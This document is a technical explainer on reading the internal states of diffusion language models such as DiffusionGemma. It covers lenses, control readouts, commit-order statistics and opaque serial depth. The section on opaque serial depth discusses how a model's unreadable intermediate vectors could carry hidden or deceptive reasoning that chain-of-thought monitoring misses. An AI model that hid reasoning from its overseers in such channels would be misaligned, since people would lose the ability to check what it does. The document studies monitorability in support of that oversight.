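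They also checked whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. They found the directions in the hidden state whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed those directions from the model's state. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that influenced the lens most also tended to influence the model most, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that strongly influenced the lens but hardly affected the model. These results are better evidence that the lens and the model use the same information than readable output alone.

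The tuned lens assumes that a linear translation is enough, and it can make a layer seem closer to the final output than it is. A translator learns to predict the final output from whatever the layer contains. Suppose an early layer encodes only that a sentence is a question. The translator may have learned that questions end with a question mark, so the lens shows one at the end, even though the model itself doesn't compute this until ten layers later. The training also does nothing to make the lens show information that is irrelevant to the token at that position.

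The same idea could work across steps. A translator trained for AUTR's canvas after step 16, for example, could let the readout avoid treating a half-written canvas as a finished one. The translator should take only the canvas as input. AUTR's latent vector already determines the finished canvas, so a translator given that vector might learn to predict the sentence from it without using the canvas.

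### Lenses on diffusion models

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) applied the logit lens to four diffusion language models at many layers and steps. They measured how often the top token at a position matched the token in the finished text.

One of the models, MDLM, has 124 million parameters. Its output layer normally adjusts the hidden state according to the noise level, meaning how much of the canvas is still masked. When Zhou and colleagues used only the output matrix, without this adjustment, the match never rose above about 8%. With the adjustment, it reached 87% at the last layer and step. Someone who tried only the first version might have concluded that MDLM's hidden states contain almost nothing about the text. SEDD, a model with the same architecture and training data but a different training objective, reached 72% without the adjustment.

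The 87% overstates how well the readout works, though, because it includes positions where the token is already on the canvas and the network only has to reproduce it. At positions still masked, the match rose from 3.6% at the start to 53.1% at the last step. Anyone measuring a readout on a canvas model should score the masked positions separately.

In the two larger models, Dream (7 billion parameters) and LLaDA (8 billion), the final tokens became readable only from layer 22 of 28 in Dream and layer 26 of 32 in LLaDA. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as predictions forming abruptly at those layers. Another explanation is that the predictions form gradually and only their format changes abruptly. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of hidden states often change sharply at the final layer of left-to-right models. A tuned lens would help decide between the two explanations.

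Engels and colleagues report that they struggled to get the logit lens working on DiffusionGemma's intermediate layers. They don't know why, and they list the tuned lens among the things to try next. They did manage to read what passes between steps, as described below.

### Controls for a readout

All of these readouts print words even when there is nothing to find, so before trusting a draft, an inspector should run the same readout on states that can't contain a draft.

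The first state to try is an empty canvas, which in AUTR means setting every slot to zero, keeping the latent vector, and running the same beam search. Suppose the real canvas after step 24 gives 9 of the 19 tokens in the finished sentence, and the empty canvas gives 7. Then the canvas has added only two correct tokens, and the latent vector and the readout's biases may account for the other seven. This control would also show whether "witty banter", the phrase that fills the snapshot after step 8, depends on the canvas.

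To test whether each slot holds its own word, the inspector shuffles the vectors in the canvas and reads it again. If the vector in slot 4 holds "door", the word should move with it. If the text hardly changes, it is coming from somewhere else. Beam search may produce a normal word order even when the slots do hold the words, so it also helps to pair the canvas of one sentence with the latent vector of another. The readout should then match the sentence that supplied the canvas.

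To make a random state for comparison, the inspector fills the slots with random vectors that have the same average and spread as real ones at that step. Vectors of the wrong size could produce gibberish for that reason alone, which would bias the comparison in favor of the real canvas. If the random state also produces phrases that sound like a first draft, then such phrases are not evidence that the real canvas contains one. With a logit lens, the same control shows which words the lens tends to produce whatever the state.

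These comparisons need many sentences and a fixed score to be fair. The score could be the number of words from the finished sentence that the readout recovers, or the probability it gives to that sentence. Common words such as "the" will match by chance in all the conditions, so the meaningful measure is the difference in score between the real canvas and the controls.

### What DiffusionGemma passes from step to step

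Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma in June 2026. It is adapted from Gemma 4 26B A4B, a left-to-right model, and has a canvas of 256 tokens. It passes those tokens from each step to the next, along with one vector per slot. Google calls passing these vectors self-conditioning.

At the end of a step, the network has a logit for every token in the vocabulary at every slot. The program divides the logits by a number called the temperature, which lies between 0.8 and 0.4 depending on the step, and applies softmax to get probabilities. It then computes the self-conditioning matrix:

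S = softmax(logits) W_E

W_E is the table of token embeddings. Each row of S is therefore an average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities at that slot. Take the logits of 2 for "door", 1 for "window" and 0 for "book" from the first section. At a temperature of 0.8, the probabilities are 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06, and the row is

0.73 e(door) + 0.21 e(window) + 0.06 e(book)

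At a temperature of 0.4, the same logits give probabilities of 0.92, 0.075 and 0.006. Temperature alone can therefore change how confident the model appears between two steps, so an inspector comparing steps should use the logits before they are divided by the temperature.

The next step passes S through a small network and adds the result to the embeddings of the tokens on the canvas. Where the model's prediction is uncertain, the sampling rule replaces the token on the canvas with a random one, but S still carries the model's partial guess, which can't be read from the canvas alone.

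Each row of S is a blend of token embeddings weighted by probabilities, so it can't be read directly as words. The probabilities generally can't be recovered from the row either, because the vocabulary has many more tokens than an embedding has numbers, and different sets of probabilities can produce the same row. In practice, an inspector can record the probabilities before the program blends them. This record contains slightly more information than S passes to the next step, because S doesn't preserve the difference between sets of probabilities that produce the same row.

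A list of probabilities for the entire vocabulary is also hard to interpret. Engels and colleagues point out that DiffusionGemma could weigh several options for a token without this showing in its text. In principle, it could also store information in the pattern of thousands of tiny probabilities, where nobody would notice it.

*Designing Transformers for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents LangDit, which, like DiffusionGemma, works with such blends. Its working state consists of noisy embeddings, and it feeds probability-weighted averages of embeddings back into later steps. Because the canvas holds no tokens, an inspector would need a readout at every step. LangDit's output layer doesn't share weights with the embedding table, so the word with the nearest embedding could easily differ from the output layer's top word.

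Every DiffusionGemma run begins much like the controls described above, with a canvas of random tokens and an S of all zeros. The first step's predictions, including the early estimate of the answer's length mentioned in the previous section, must therefore come from the prompt and the network's training.

### Cutting the vectors down to a few tokens

Engels and colleagues tested whether DiffusionGemma needs everything in S. At every step and slot, they kept the most probable tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. They then computed S from the altered probabilities and let the model continue. They kept the top *k* tokens in one version and every token above a threshold *p* in another.

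Suppose a slot gives "door" a probability of 0.70 and "gate" 0.25, and the remaining 0.05 is scattered over thousands of other tokens. With a threshold of 0.03, "door" and "gate" keep their exact probabilities and the other tokens split the 0.05 equally, so any information in their original probabilities is lost.

They ran the altered model on tests of programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. It matched the unmodified model when it kept only the top 8 tokens, and also when it kept only those with a probability above 0.03. Because probabilities add up to 1, at most 33 tokens can pass that threshold at one slot, and usually far fewer will.

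The result is stronger evidence than a readable snapshot because Engels and colleagues removed the information and observed the effect. But their method used an even spread over all the unlikely tokens, which the model never encountered in training. This could have lowered its scores for reasons unrelated to the lost information.

But the scores are averages over benchmarks, and Engels and colleagues leave open whether the altered model fails on particular problems. The tokens that remain also keep their exact probabilities, so the next step still receives a blend, 0.70 of one vector and 0.25 of another. A reader who sees only the words "door" and "gate" doesn't see these proportions. The experiment shows that a handful of weighted tokens is enough for these tests, but not that the words alone would be enough.

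### What the surviving tokens were

A short list of tokens is useful only if a person can make sense of it. Engels and colleagues therefore ran the unmodified model on 800 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They let it write up to four canvases per prompt and made it use all 48 steps each time. At each step and slot, they extracted the tokens that the two successful restrictions would have kept. They then put each token in the first of these categories that fitted:

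| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Final token | The token that ends up in this slot |
| Adjacent token | A token that ends up within 10 positions of this slot |
| Similar to final | One of the 50 closest tokens, by embedding, to the one that ends up here |
| Similar to adjacent | The same, for a token that ends up nearby |
| Other | None of these; counted as uninterpretable |

With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of the tokens fitted one of the first four categories, even at the earliest steps, so most of what passes between steps consists of guesses about the text at or near the slot.

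The top-8 rule left many more tokens in "other", especially late in the process. By then the network often puts nearly all its probability on a single token, but the rule still keeps eight, so the other seven have probabilities close to zero. The threshold drops them. Engels and colleagues regard these extra tokens as noise but can't rule out that they carry some hidden reasoning, because the top-8 version of the model still receives them.

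The categories are fairly generous. With up to 21 positions to match and 50 similar tokens for each, around a thousand different tokens could count as explained at a single slot. That is still a small part of the vocabulary, so a token drawn at random would rarely qualify, but commas and words like "the" appear within 10 positions of almost anything. A shuffled control would help here too. It would score the tokens from one response against the finished text of another to see how many still match.

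The scoring also requires the finished text, so someone watching the model at step 3 can't tell which tokens are guesses about it. Knowing that a token is a guess about a nearby word also doesn't tell us what effect the guess had. In one case study by Engels and colleagues, the model's arithmetic depended on a digit that it later replaced, so the digit never appeared in the answer.

### Opaque serial depth

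One measure of transparency depends heavily on whether the vectors count as readable. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. Developers read this text to check what a model is doing, but the check is less useful if the model can reason at length without writing anything down.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a way to measure how much step-by-step computation a model can do between points where a person can read its intermediate results. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. They mark the readable points, such as the tokens a model writes. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest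 chain between two such points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

Their small example is a network with one input, two layers of four units, and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes two operations in a row. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (one operation, since all four multiplications can happen at once), adds the results in pairs (two) and applies the function (one). The output takes three more, so the total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Making the layers wider hardly increases the depth, because adding a thousand numbers in pairs takes only ten rounds.

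In a left-to-right model, the longest unreadable chain is one pass through the network, because every pass ends in a token. In a diffusion model it depends on the state between steps. If that state is readable, the chain ends after each step. If not, it runs through all of them. Engels and colleagues computed both cases, for a context of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Compared with Gemma 4 |
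|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes the maximum of 48 steps. DiffusionGemma normally stops after 12 to 16, which would make it roughly 8 to 10 times as deep as Gemma 4. The figures are also upper bounds from an automatic calculator. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked this calculator against hand calculations for Gemma 3 models, its estimates were about 28% too high. The ratios are therefore approximate, but an error of that size is far too small to explain the gap between 1.1 and 28.6.

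The lower figure depends on the token experiments and strictly applies to the altered model, which passes on only a few likely tokens. The ordinary DiffusionGemma still passes the full vectors, but the experiments suggest that it gains little from the additional information in them, at least on those benchmarks. A developer who wanted more certainty could run the altered version with no measured loss in performance.

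Researchers disagree about whether this is enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether an intermediate state is readable. One is to test whether people can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to ask what training optimized the state for, since training a model to imitate human writing gives its tokens roughly their ordinary meanings. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, develops the second approach into a stricter rule. A state counts as readable only if it consists of tokens that get their meanings from such training and the model goes on using them as text. LLaDA and Dream, which pass only tokens between steps, meet this standard. DiffusionGemma doesn't, so Sheffield and colleagues consider its opaque serial depth high.

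Their rule would probably exclude the altered model too, because a blend of eight tokens is a sum of token embeddings. They classify feeding such a sum back into the model as unreadable, since such sums never occur when a model learns from ordinary text.

The two groups are partly answering different questions. Sheffield and colleagues want a rule that a company can apply to a model's design before training, which excludes experiments on a finished model. Engels and colleagues examined one finished model and found its vectors mostly readable. The two groups can both be right about DiffusionGemma. They differ more clearly about the future. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that inspecting internal states can fully replace readable text, and they expect inspection to work less well as models grow.

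Engels and colleagues share some of this concern and call their own argument "not airtight". They note that written reasoning can already mislead, and that calling a translated vector "interpretable" carries an even greater risk of making hidden or deceptive reasoning seem harmless. They also think the result may depend on how Google built and trained this particular model. The formula for S pulls the vectors towards token embeddings. Another design might lack that pull, and this one might lose it after heavy reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers, since such training does nothing to keep the intermediate states readable to people.

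## Working out the order in which the text took shape

Once a readout has turned each snapshot into words, comparing the snapshots shows which parts of the text the model settled first. With five slots and four steps, the order is easy to see. But DiffusionGemma fills 256 slots in about a dozen steps, settling many at once and reopening some later. To claim that such a model writes from left to right, or structure first, a researcher needs a rule for deciding when each slot settled and a way to summarize the results across hundreds of slots.

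### When a slot counts as settled

One option is to date each slot by the step at which it last changed. By that rule, the five words in the first section's invented run, "she closed the door quietly", settled at steps 1, 3, 1, 1 and 4.

Another option is the first-commit time, the first step at which the program commits any token to the slot. If the program had committed "opened" to slot 2 at step 2 and replaced it at step 3, the first-commit time would be 2 and the last-change time would be 3. The first-commit time marks when the model's confidence was high enough to commit something, while the last-change time marks when the final word arrived. In their heatmaps, Engels and colleagues use the step from which the network's top prediction for a slot stops changing.

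In plain masked diffusion, the first commit and the last change always happen at the same step, because a committed token can't change. In DiffusionGemma they can be several steps apart, because the program reselects which tokens to keep at every step.

### DiffusionGemma's commit rule

At each step the network computes probabilities for all 256 slots, and the program draws a candidate token for each one. It then keeps the candidates from the slots with the lowest entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

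H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

A slot with a probability of 0.99 on "door" and 0.01 on "gate" has an entropy of 0.056 nats. An even split between the two words gives 0.69 nats.

The program sorts the slots from lowest entropy to highest and accepts the first k of them, with k as large as possible, such that

(H_1 + … + H_k) − H_k ≤ 0.1

Suppose five slots have entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.40 and 1.20. The program accepts the first four because the formula subtracts the largest entropy in the accepted group, 0.40, which leaves a counted sum of 0.09. Accepting the fifth would raise the counted sum to 0.49, which is over the limit, so the program rejects that slot.

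The rule limits clashes such as "she sell", which can occur when the program draws each slot separately. Hugging Face's *DiffusionGemma*, the documentation for a widely used version of the program, describes the left side of the formula as an upper bound on the mutual information between the accepted tokens, a measure of how much they depend on one another. If the mutual information is close to zero, the program loses little by drawing the tokens independently.

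Every slot that is not accepted gets a new random token. At the next step the program runs the selection again over the whole canvas, so a slot accepted at one step can be rejected at the next. Shen, Ku and colleagues (2026) write in *One Block Ahead* that acceptance "binds for one step only". A snapshot of the canvas therefore contains both accepted tokens and random ones. To follow the model's progress, an inspector also needs to record the network's top predictions and which slots were accepted.

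The program stops when the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the top predictions match those of the previous step, or when it reaches 48 steps. According to vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for running language models, the program then outputs the top prediction for every slot, not the partly random canvas it was passing between steps. An average of 0.005 over 256 slots adds up to 1.28, far more than the budget of 0.1. Some slots can therefore reach the final text without the program ever accepting them, and these slots have no first-commit time.

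### Kendall's correlation

If the model wrote strictly from left to right, a token further to the right would always have a later commit time. Kendall's rank correlation measures how close a run comes to this by looking at every pair of tokens. Let C be the number of pairs in which the left token came first, D the number in which the right token came first, T the number of ties (both tokens committed at the same step), and N the number of all pairs. The tie-aware version, written τ_b, is

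τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T) × N)

A value of 1 means strictly left to right, −1 means strictly right to left, and values near 0 mean no overall direction.

Suppose the program commits four tokens at steps 1, 2, 1 and 3. In four of the six pairs, the left token came first. The second and third tokens are in reverse order, and the first and third are tied. The correlation is (4 − 1) / √(5 × 6), or about 0.55. For the invented run, with last changes at steps 1, 3, 1, 1 and 4, it is 0.36.

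### Commit order in 600 generations

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) applied this measure to DiffusionGemma in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*. They attached a recorder to the function that accepts tokens and logged when the function first accepted each slot and the slot's entropy at that point. The recorder did not change the model. The program calls this function once per step, so their "accept-calls" are the steps described here.

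They call DiffusionGemma a masked diffusion model and describe a reopened slot as returning to "masked", but the canvas starts with random tokens and, according to Google's explanation of the model, there is no mask token. The mislabel doesn't affect the measurements, which depend only on which slots the function accepted, but it makes reopening look stranger than it is. Reopening follows from DiffusionGemma's commit rule, though it would be an anomaly in a plain masked model.

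For the main results, Asaria and colleagues used six types of task with 20 prompts each, and ran every prompt five times with different random seeds. They had already chosen their measures using a separate set of prompts. The last column below is derived from the correlations and the ties, and does not appear in their paper. It is approximate because both are averages.

| Task | Correlation (95% interval) | Tokens committed per step | Pairs committed at the same step | Left token first, among the other pairs |
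|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math (GSM8K) | 0.51 (0.46 to 0.57) | 25.5 | 28% | 80% |
| Completing code (HumanEval) | 0.43 (0.32 to 0.53) | 23.0 | 49% | 80% |
| Writing code (MBPP) | 0.60 (0.56 to 0.65) | 19.8 | 19% | 84% |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 (0.42 to 0.50) | 5.8 | 50% | 83% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 (0.46 to 0.54) | 12.6 | 11% | 77% |
| JSON | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.00) | 8.5 | 72% | 46% |

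In five of the six tasks, DiffusionGemma tends to write from left to right but often departs from that order. In the sixth, where it writes JSON (structured data with named fields, brackets and quotation marks), it commits most pairs of tokens at the same step and shows almost no direction in the rest. Perhaps the prompt and the format fix so much of the output that many tokens are predictable from the start, but the correlation can't confirm this.

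*Blurring the Block Boundaries* (Mann, Fhima and colleagues, 2026) gives further support for the lean to the right. Its method for speeding up such models assumes that the rightmost accepted position advances gradually through the canvas, and that the model accepts each new rightmost token mainly because of the tokens to its left. The paper reports evidence for both assumptions. It also reports uneven progress on a set of programming problems, where the slow stretches at the start and end of each canvas took 40% of DiffusionGemma's steps but produced only 17% of the tokens. The other steps averaged over three times as many tokens each. The model may therefore settle a lot of text between committing one token at step 6 and another at step 8.

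*Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond* (2026) sorts tokens by part of speech rather than position to analyze LoMDM, a masked diffusion model that learns its own generation order. When LoMDM wrote 256 texts of 128 tokens each, articles and prepositions made up 33% of the new tokens in the first 16 steps and 17% in the last 16. Kendall's correlation with position could miss this pattern entirely, because these words occur throughout a sentence.

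### Padding, ties and reopened slots

Asaria and colleagues first computed the correlation over the whole canvas and got about −0.9, as if DiffusionGemma wrote backwards. The negative value came from the padding that fills the canvas to the right of the text. The network predicts this padding with high confidence early on, so the program commits it before the words.

A small example shows how much padding can distort the result. A program writes "she closed the door quietly" on a canvas of ten slots, committing the five padding tokens at step 1 and the words, from left to right, at steps 2 to 6. The correlation between position and step is 1 for the words alone, but −0.38 with the padding included. The remedy is to leave out padding and other special tokens before measuring anything.

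Tokens committed in the same batch are tied, so even a model that commits its text in perfect left-to-right batches can't reach a correlation of 1. If T of the N token pairs are tied, the highest possible value is √(1 − T/N). That is about 0.85 for the math task, where 28% of pairs are tied, and about 0.71 for code completion, where 49% are. The gap between the two measured correlations, 0.51 for math and 0.43 for code, is therefore little evidence that the model orders its text differently in the two tasks. Among the pairs that have an order, the left token came first about 80% of the time in both. Reporting the share of ties next to the correlation prevents this misreading.

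Reopened slots are the third problem. In the 600 generations, the program dropped a previously accepted slot 4,524 times. This never happened in 220 of them. The average was 7.5 per generation but the median was 2, so a minority of runs account for most of the reopenings. When Asaria and colleagues recomputed the correlation for the 220 generations without reopenings, it was 0.58 for math (0.51 in the full sample), 0.39 for code completion (0.43), −0.02 for JSON (−0.04) and unchanged at 0.46 for factual answers. The general conclusion still holds, although runs without reopenings may differ from the others in length or difficulty.

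This check covers the order of first commits but doesn't show how often words changed. A reopened slot may get the same token back. The program can also accept one token at step 5 and a different one in the same slot at step 6 without the recorder registering a reopening. Finding out which words changed requires storing the accepted tokens as well as the accepted slots.

### The withdrawn block reading

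DiffusionGemma writes long texts one 256-token canvas after another, so at that scale it goes from left to right by design. In an earlier analysis with two random seeds, Asaria and colleagues thought they had found the same behavior inside a single canvas. They had grouped the tokens into bins of 16, and the results looked "block-autoregressive", as if the model finished one bin before starting the next.

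They withdrew this reading after trying other bin sizes. They dated each bin by its earliest commit and correlated these dates with the bins' positions. For the math task, the results were:

| Tokens per bin | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between bins | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

A model that worked in blocks would produce a different pattern. Suppose it commits six tokens at steps 2, 1, 4, 3, 6 and 5. The correlation between single tokens is 0.6. In bins of two, the earliest commits are at steps 1, 3 and 5, and the correlation jumps to 1. DiffusionGemma shows no such jump with bins of 16 tokens. Its correlation rises steadily because larger bins hide more of the disorder inside them. The value of 0.91 also has little data behind it, since a canvas has at most four bins of 64 tokens and therefore at most six pairs of bins.

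The researchers also built an artificial comparison, the block-sequential control, which gives each token a commit time equal to its position divided by 16, rounded down. A model would produce these times if it committed one block of 16 tokens after another. The control scores 0.94 to 0.96 in the math, code and open-ended tasks, far above the real model's 0.43 to 0.60. It isn't useful for short factual answers, where it scores only 0.41, below the model's 0.46, because most of such an answer fits into one block and so has the same commit time.

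In the math task, ties account for part of the gap between the control's 0.96 and the model's 0.51. The model often commits more than 16 tokens at once, which lowers its maximum to about 0.85 whatever order it follows. That leaves about 0.34 attributable to tokens committed out of order. A fairer control would commit as many tokens at each step as the model's run did, but in left-to-right order. Any remaining gap would be due to order alone.

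### Confidence and correct answers

The recorder also stored the entropy of each slot when the program first accepted it. Asaria and colleagues averaged these values over each answer to test whether answers with lower entropy, and so higher model confidence, were more often correct. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

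On math the AUROC was 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.88. All the answers in the lowest third by entropy were correct, compared with 67% in the middle third and 62% in the highest. On factual questions the AUROC was 0.47, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.54, so confidence did not predict whether an answer was right. With only nine wrong factual answers, a weak link is still possible, but a strong one is unlikely. The model made no errors on the JSON task, so there was nothing to predict.

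The math result may partly reflect the test conditions. DiffusionGemma got 76% of these problems right, while the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives 95.8% on the same benchmark without a separate reasoning phase. DiffusionGemma's left-to-right parent, Gemma 4, also did far worse in the study (70%) than in the developers' tests. Something in the set-up, perhaps a length limit or the way the researchers extracted the answers, probably caused many of the errors. If long solutions were cut short and also had higher entropy, entropy would predict errors without revealing much about how well the model understood the problem.

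Combining the tasks would have led to a worse mistake, because the pooled AUROC of 0.44 could suggest that the model is wrong more often when it is confident. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses in the merged data. Suppose math answers have low entropy and are right 76% of the time, while factual answers have higher entropy and are right 91% of the time. In the merged data, low entropy would go with more errors because the low-entropy answers come mostly from math, the harder task. Similarly, averaging commit order over all six tasks would hide the difference between JSON and the rest.

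The study also compares the typical entropy at commit, 0.002 to 0.012, with the rule's bound of 0.1 and concludes that the model commits well inside its confidence threshold. But the bound applies to the accepted slots together, not to each one. If the program accepts 26 slots, the entropies of the lowest 25 must total no more than 0.1, an average of at most 0.004 each. Much of the low entropy therefore comes from the rule and is weak evidence of how cautious the model is.

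### Length before words

The early padding that spoils the correlation also indicates the length of the text, because the padding starts where the text ends. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After the first step, the network gave padding a probability of nearly 100% in every slot beyond position 55, although most of the words were still undecided. The finished answer had 50 tokens.

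They turned this into an estimate of the length that one can compute at any step. If p_i is the probability that slot i holds padding, then 1 − p_i is the probability that it holds part of the text. The expected length is the sum over all slots:

E[L] = Σ_i (1 − p_i)

For a canvas of six slots with padding probabilities of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1, the expected length is 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0 = 3.6 tokens. The estimate can't exceed the size of the canvas, so if an answer continues onto a second canvas, the estimate shows only that the first will be full.

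When Engels and colleagues varied the number of sentences in the photosynthesis request, the estimate after one step closely followed the final length, and two steps later it was almost exact. This is much firmer evidence than the single attention plot used to claim that AUTR settles its length first, because we can compare the estimate with the actual length. But the test only used variations on one prompt, and asking for a given number of sentences already gives a lot of information about the length. A prompt that doesn't specify a length, such as "Is this proof correct?", would be a harder test.

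### Corrected answers and skeleton-first code

In the run about square numbers from the first section, DiffusionGemma corrected its answer from 9 to 8 while filling in the reasoning that follows the answer in the text. A left-to-right model would have had to choose its answer before writing any of that reasoning.

This doesn't always work. In other runs, Engels and colleagues saw the model "lock in" an early answer that the reasoning that followed could no longer change. This was common when a correction would have changed the number of tokens, so that everything after the answer had to move by a slot. They suggest that the model can correct itself only if it stays uncertain about the answer until the reasoning is finished. Researchers could test this idea on many problems using the probabilities recorded at each step.

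When writing code, the model often starts with the framework. When Engels and colleagues asked for a Python function to find the longest contiguous subarray in a list, the model first wrote the function's name and the markers around the code block, then the main loop. It wrote the variables the loop needs and the comments last, although they appear earlier in the function than some of the code already written. Engels and colleagues report the same pattern in many other coding prompts but don't give a count.

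This can be consistent with the positive correlations for code in the larger study, because a framework can itself grow from left to right. For example, a program might write ten tokens in five pairs, committing the first, third and fifth pairs at steps 1, 2 and 3 and then filling in the second and fourth at steps 4 and 5. The framework clearly comes first, but the correlation is 0.38, not far from the 0.43 for code completion. A moderate correlation therefore can't distinguish this pattern from a left-to-right order with random exceptions. Distinguishing them would require labelling the tokens by their role in the code and comparing the commit times of the groups.

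### Words spread over several slots

The network sometimes predicts a word before fixing its position, which Engels and colleagues call token smearing. In a function that checks whether brackets are balanced, the word "bracket" was sure to appear in the description at the top, and the network gave it some probability across a long run of neighboring slots before placing it in its final ones. Line breaks and commas often behave this way. The researchers saw no smearing when the network continued a Collatz sequence, where each number depends on the one before, so the network can't predict far ahead.

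Smearing makes it harder to tell when a word was chosen. Suppose the network assigns "door" a probability of 1 of appearing once, split equally between slot 4 and slot 5. Each slot then has an entropy of at least 0.69, and the commit rule can accept at most one of them. The program may not commit "door" until step 6, even though the word was certain from step 2 and only its position was undecided. To date the choice of word separately from the choice of position, one can add up the word's probability over neighboring slots and see when the total levels off.

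Whole drafts can overlap in the same way. In the run about square numbers, before the model arrived at 9, it was divided between a one-digit answer and a two-digit one, most likely 12. Since each digit takes up a slot, everything after the answer stood one slot further along in the second draft. With invented wording, the two drafts would look like this:

| | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
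| Two-digit draft | 1 | 2 | squares |
| One-digit draft | 9 | squares | between |

At step 3, both drafts had roughly equal probability, and at step 4 the one-digit draft won. Someone who printed only the top token in each slot at step 3 might have seen "9 2 squares" and thought the output was incoherent, when the network was assigning probability to two sensible sentences. Printing the top two tokens in each slot helps, but it doesn't show which tokens in adjacent slots belong together.

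Engels and colleagues compare this to beam search and find it somewhat worrying, because a model that can hold several drafts at once is harder to follow. So far they have seen it only with drafts that differ in spacing. They looked for cases where the model kept two drafts with quite different meanings but found no convincing example.

### A digit that disappears

In all these cases, the finished text contains most of what one needs to understand how the model produced it, but Engels and colleagues also found a case where it doesn't. They gave DiffusionGemma a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones and told it to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units position. In the Fibonacci sequence, for example, 13 would become "1Gold", but the next term, 21, is still 8 + 13. The model needs the 3 for its arithmetic but must not leave it in the answer.

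DiffusionGemma sometimes solved this by writing the 3 first. It kept the digit on the canvas until the later terms had settled, then replaced it with "Gold". In other runs "Gold" never ranked higher than second or third among the predictions, and the 3 remained. The researchers call the digit causally necessary for the later terms. Their evidence is the order of events, which fits that account well, but they don't report changing the digit to see whether the later terms changed with it.

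This case also shows a weakness of first-commit times. If the program accepted the 3 at step 4 and replaced it with "Gold" at step 10, a list of final words ordered by first-commit time would place "Gold" at step 4, before the numbers that the model computed between those steps. For slots whose token changes, the record needs both steps.

### How common the patterns are

The corrected answer and the two overlapping drafts come from a single run on a single prompt, and the vanishing digit comes from one specially designed task. The evidence for early length prediction is broader but still rests on one type of request. Engels and colleagues report seeing smearing and framework-first code often, but do not give the share of texts. They list how often all these patterns occur, and what triggers them, among the open problems.

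The larger study can't fill this gap, because it recorded which slots the program accepted but not the tokens in them. Also saving the top few tokens for every slot at every step would let researchers count how often an accepted word differs from the final one, and how often the change turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. The recording takes little compute. Asaria and colleagues needed less than one hour on a single graphics processor for their entire study.

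## Recording attention weights and reading them alongside the memory

Snapshots and commit times show what was on the canvas and when it changed. Attention weights can also show where the network wrote at each step, or which positions it used. There are far more weights than words, so a reader has to leave most of them out.

### What to record

In AUTR, the network computes one write weight for each slot at each step. With 40 slots and 40 steps, the full record for a sentence is 1,600 numbers, which fit in a single picture. Shah and colleagues plotted only the running totals, but saving the separate weights is better because anyone can compute the totals from them later.

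A transformer also has read weights, and many more of them. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel, each with its own learned settings. Each head computes a weight for every pair of positions at every step. With 32 layers of 32 heads, a canvas of 256 slots and 64 steps, that makes 4.3 billion weights, or 8.6 gigabytes at two bytes each, before counting the prompt.

The network computes the weights of step t from the canvas after step t − 1 and uses them to help produce the canvas after step t. In the invented run from the first section, slot 5 changes from "slowly" to "quietly" at step 4, so any read weight on slot 5 at that step applies to "slowly". A plot labelled with the finished sentence would wrongly show the network reading "quietly" before that word was on the canvas.

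Some models also require shifting the attention weights by one position. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) explains that Dream's developers adapted it from a left-to-right model, and that it still uses the state at each position to predict the next token. Its prediction for slot 5 therefore uses the attention weights of position 4.

A shift like this can change the results a lot. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) used the attention in a German-to-English translation model to guess which German word each English word came from. The error rate in the best layer was 47.7% when they matched the weights with the word the model was about to write, and 29.8% when they matched them with the word it had just taken in.

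### Heads, layers and steps

Most published attention maps are averages over heads. Suppose two heads help to compute what belongs in slot 5:

| | "closed" | "the" | "door" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Head B | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The average ranks "the" first, though neither head does. Head A attends mostly to the verb and head B mostly to the noun, which the average doesn't show. Showing a single head can also mislead, because with 1,024 heads to choose from, a researcher can probably find one that fits almost any interpretation of the sentence.

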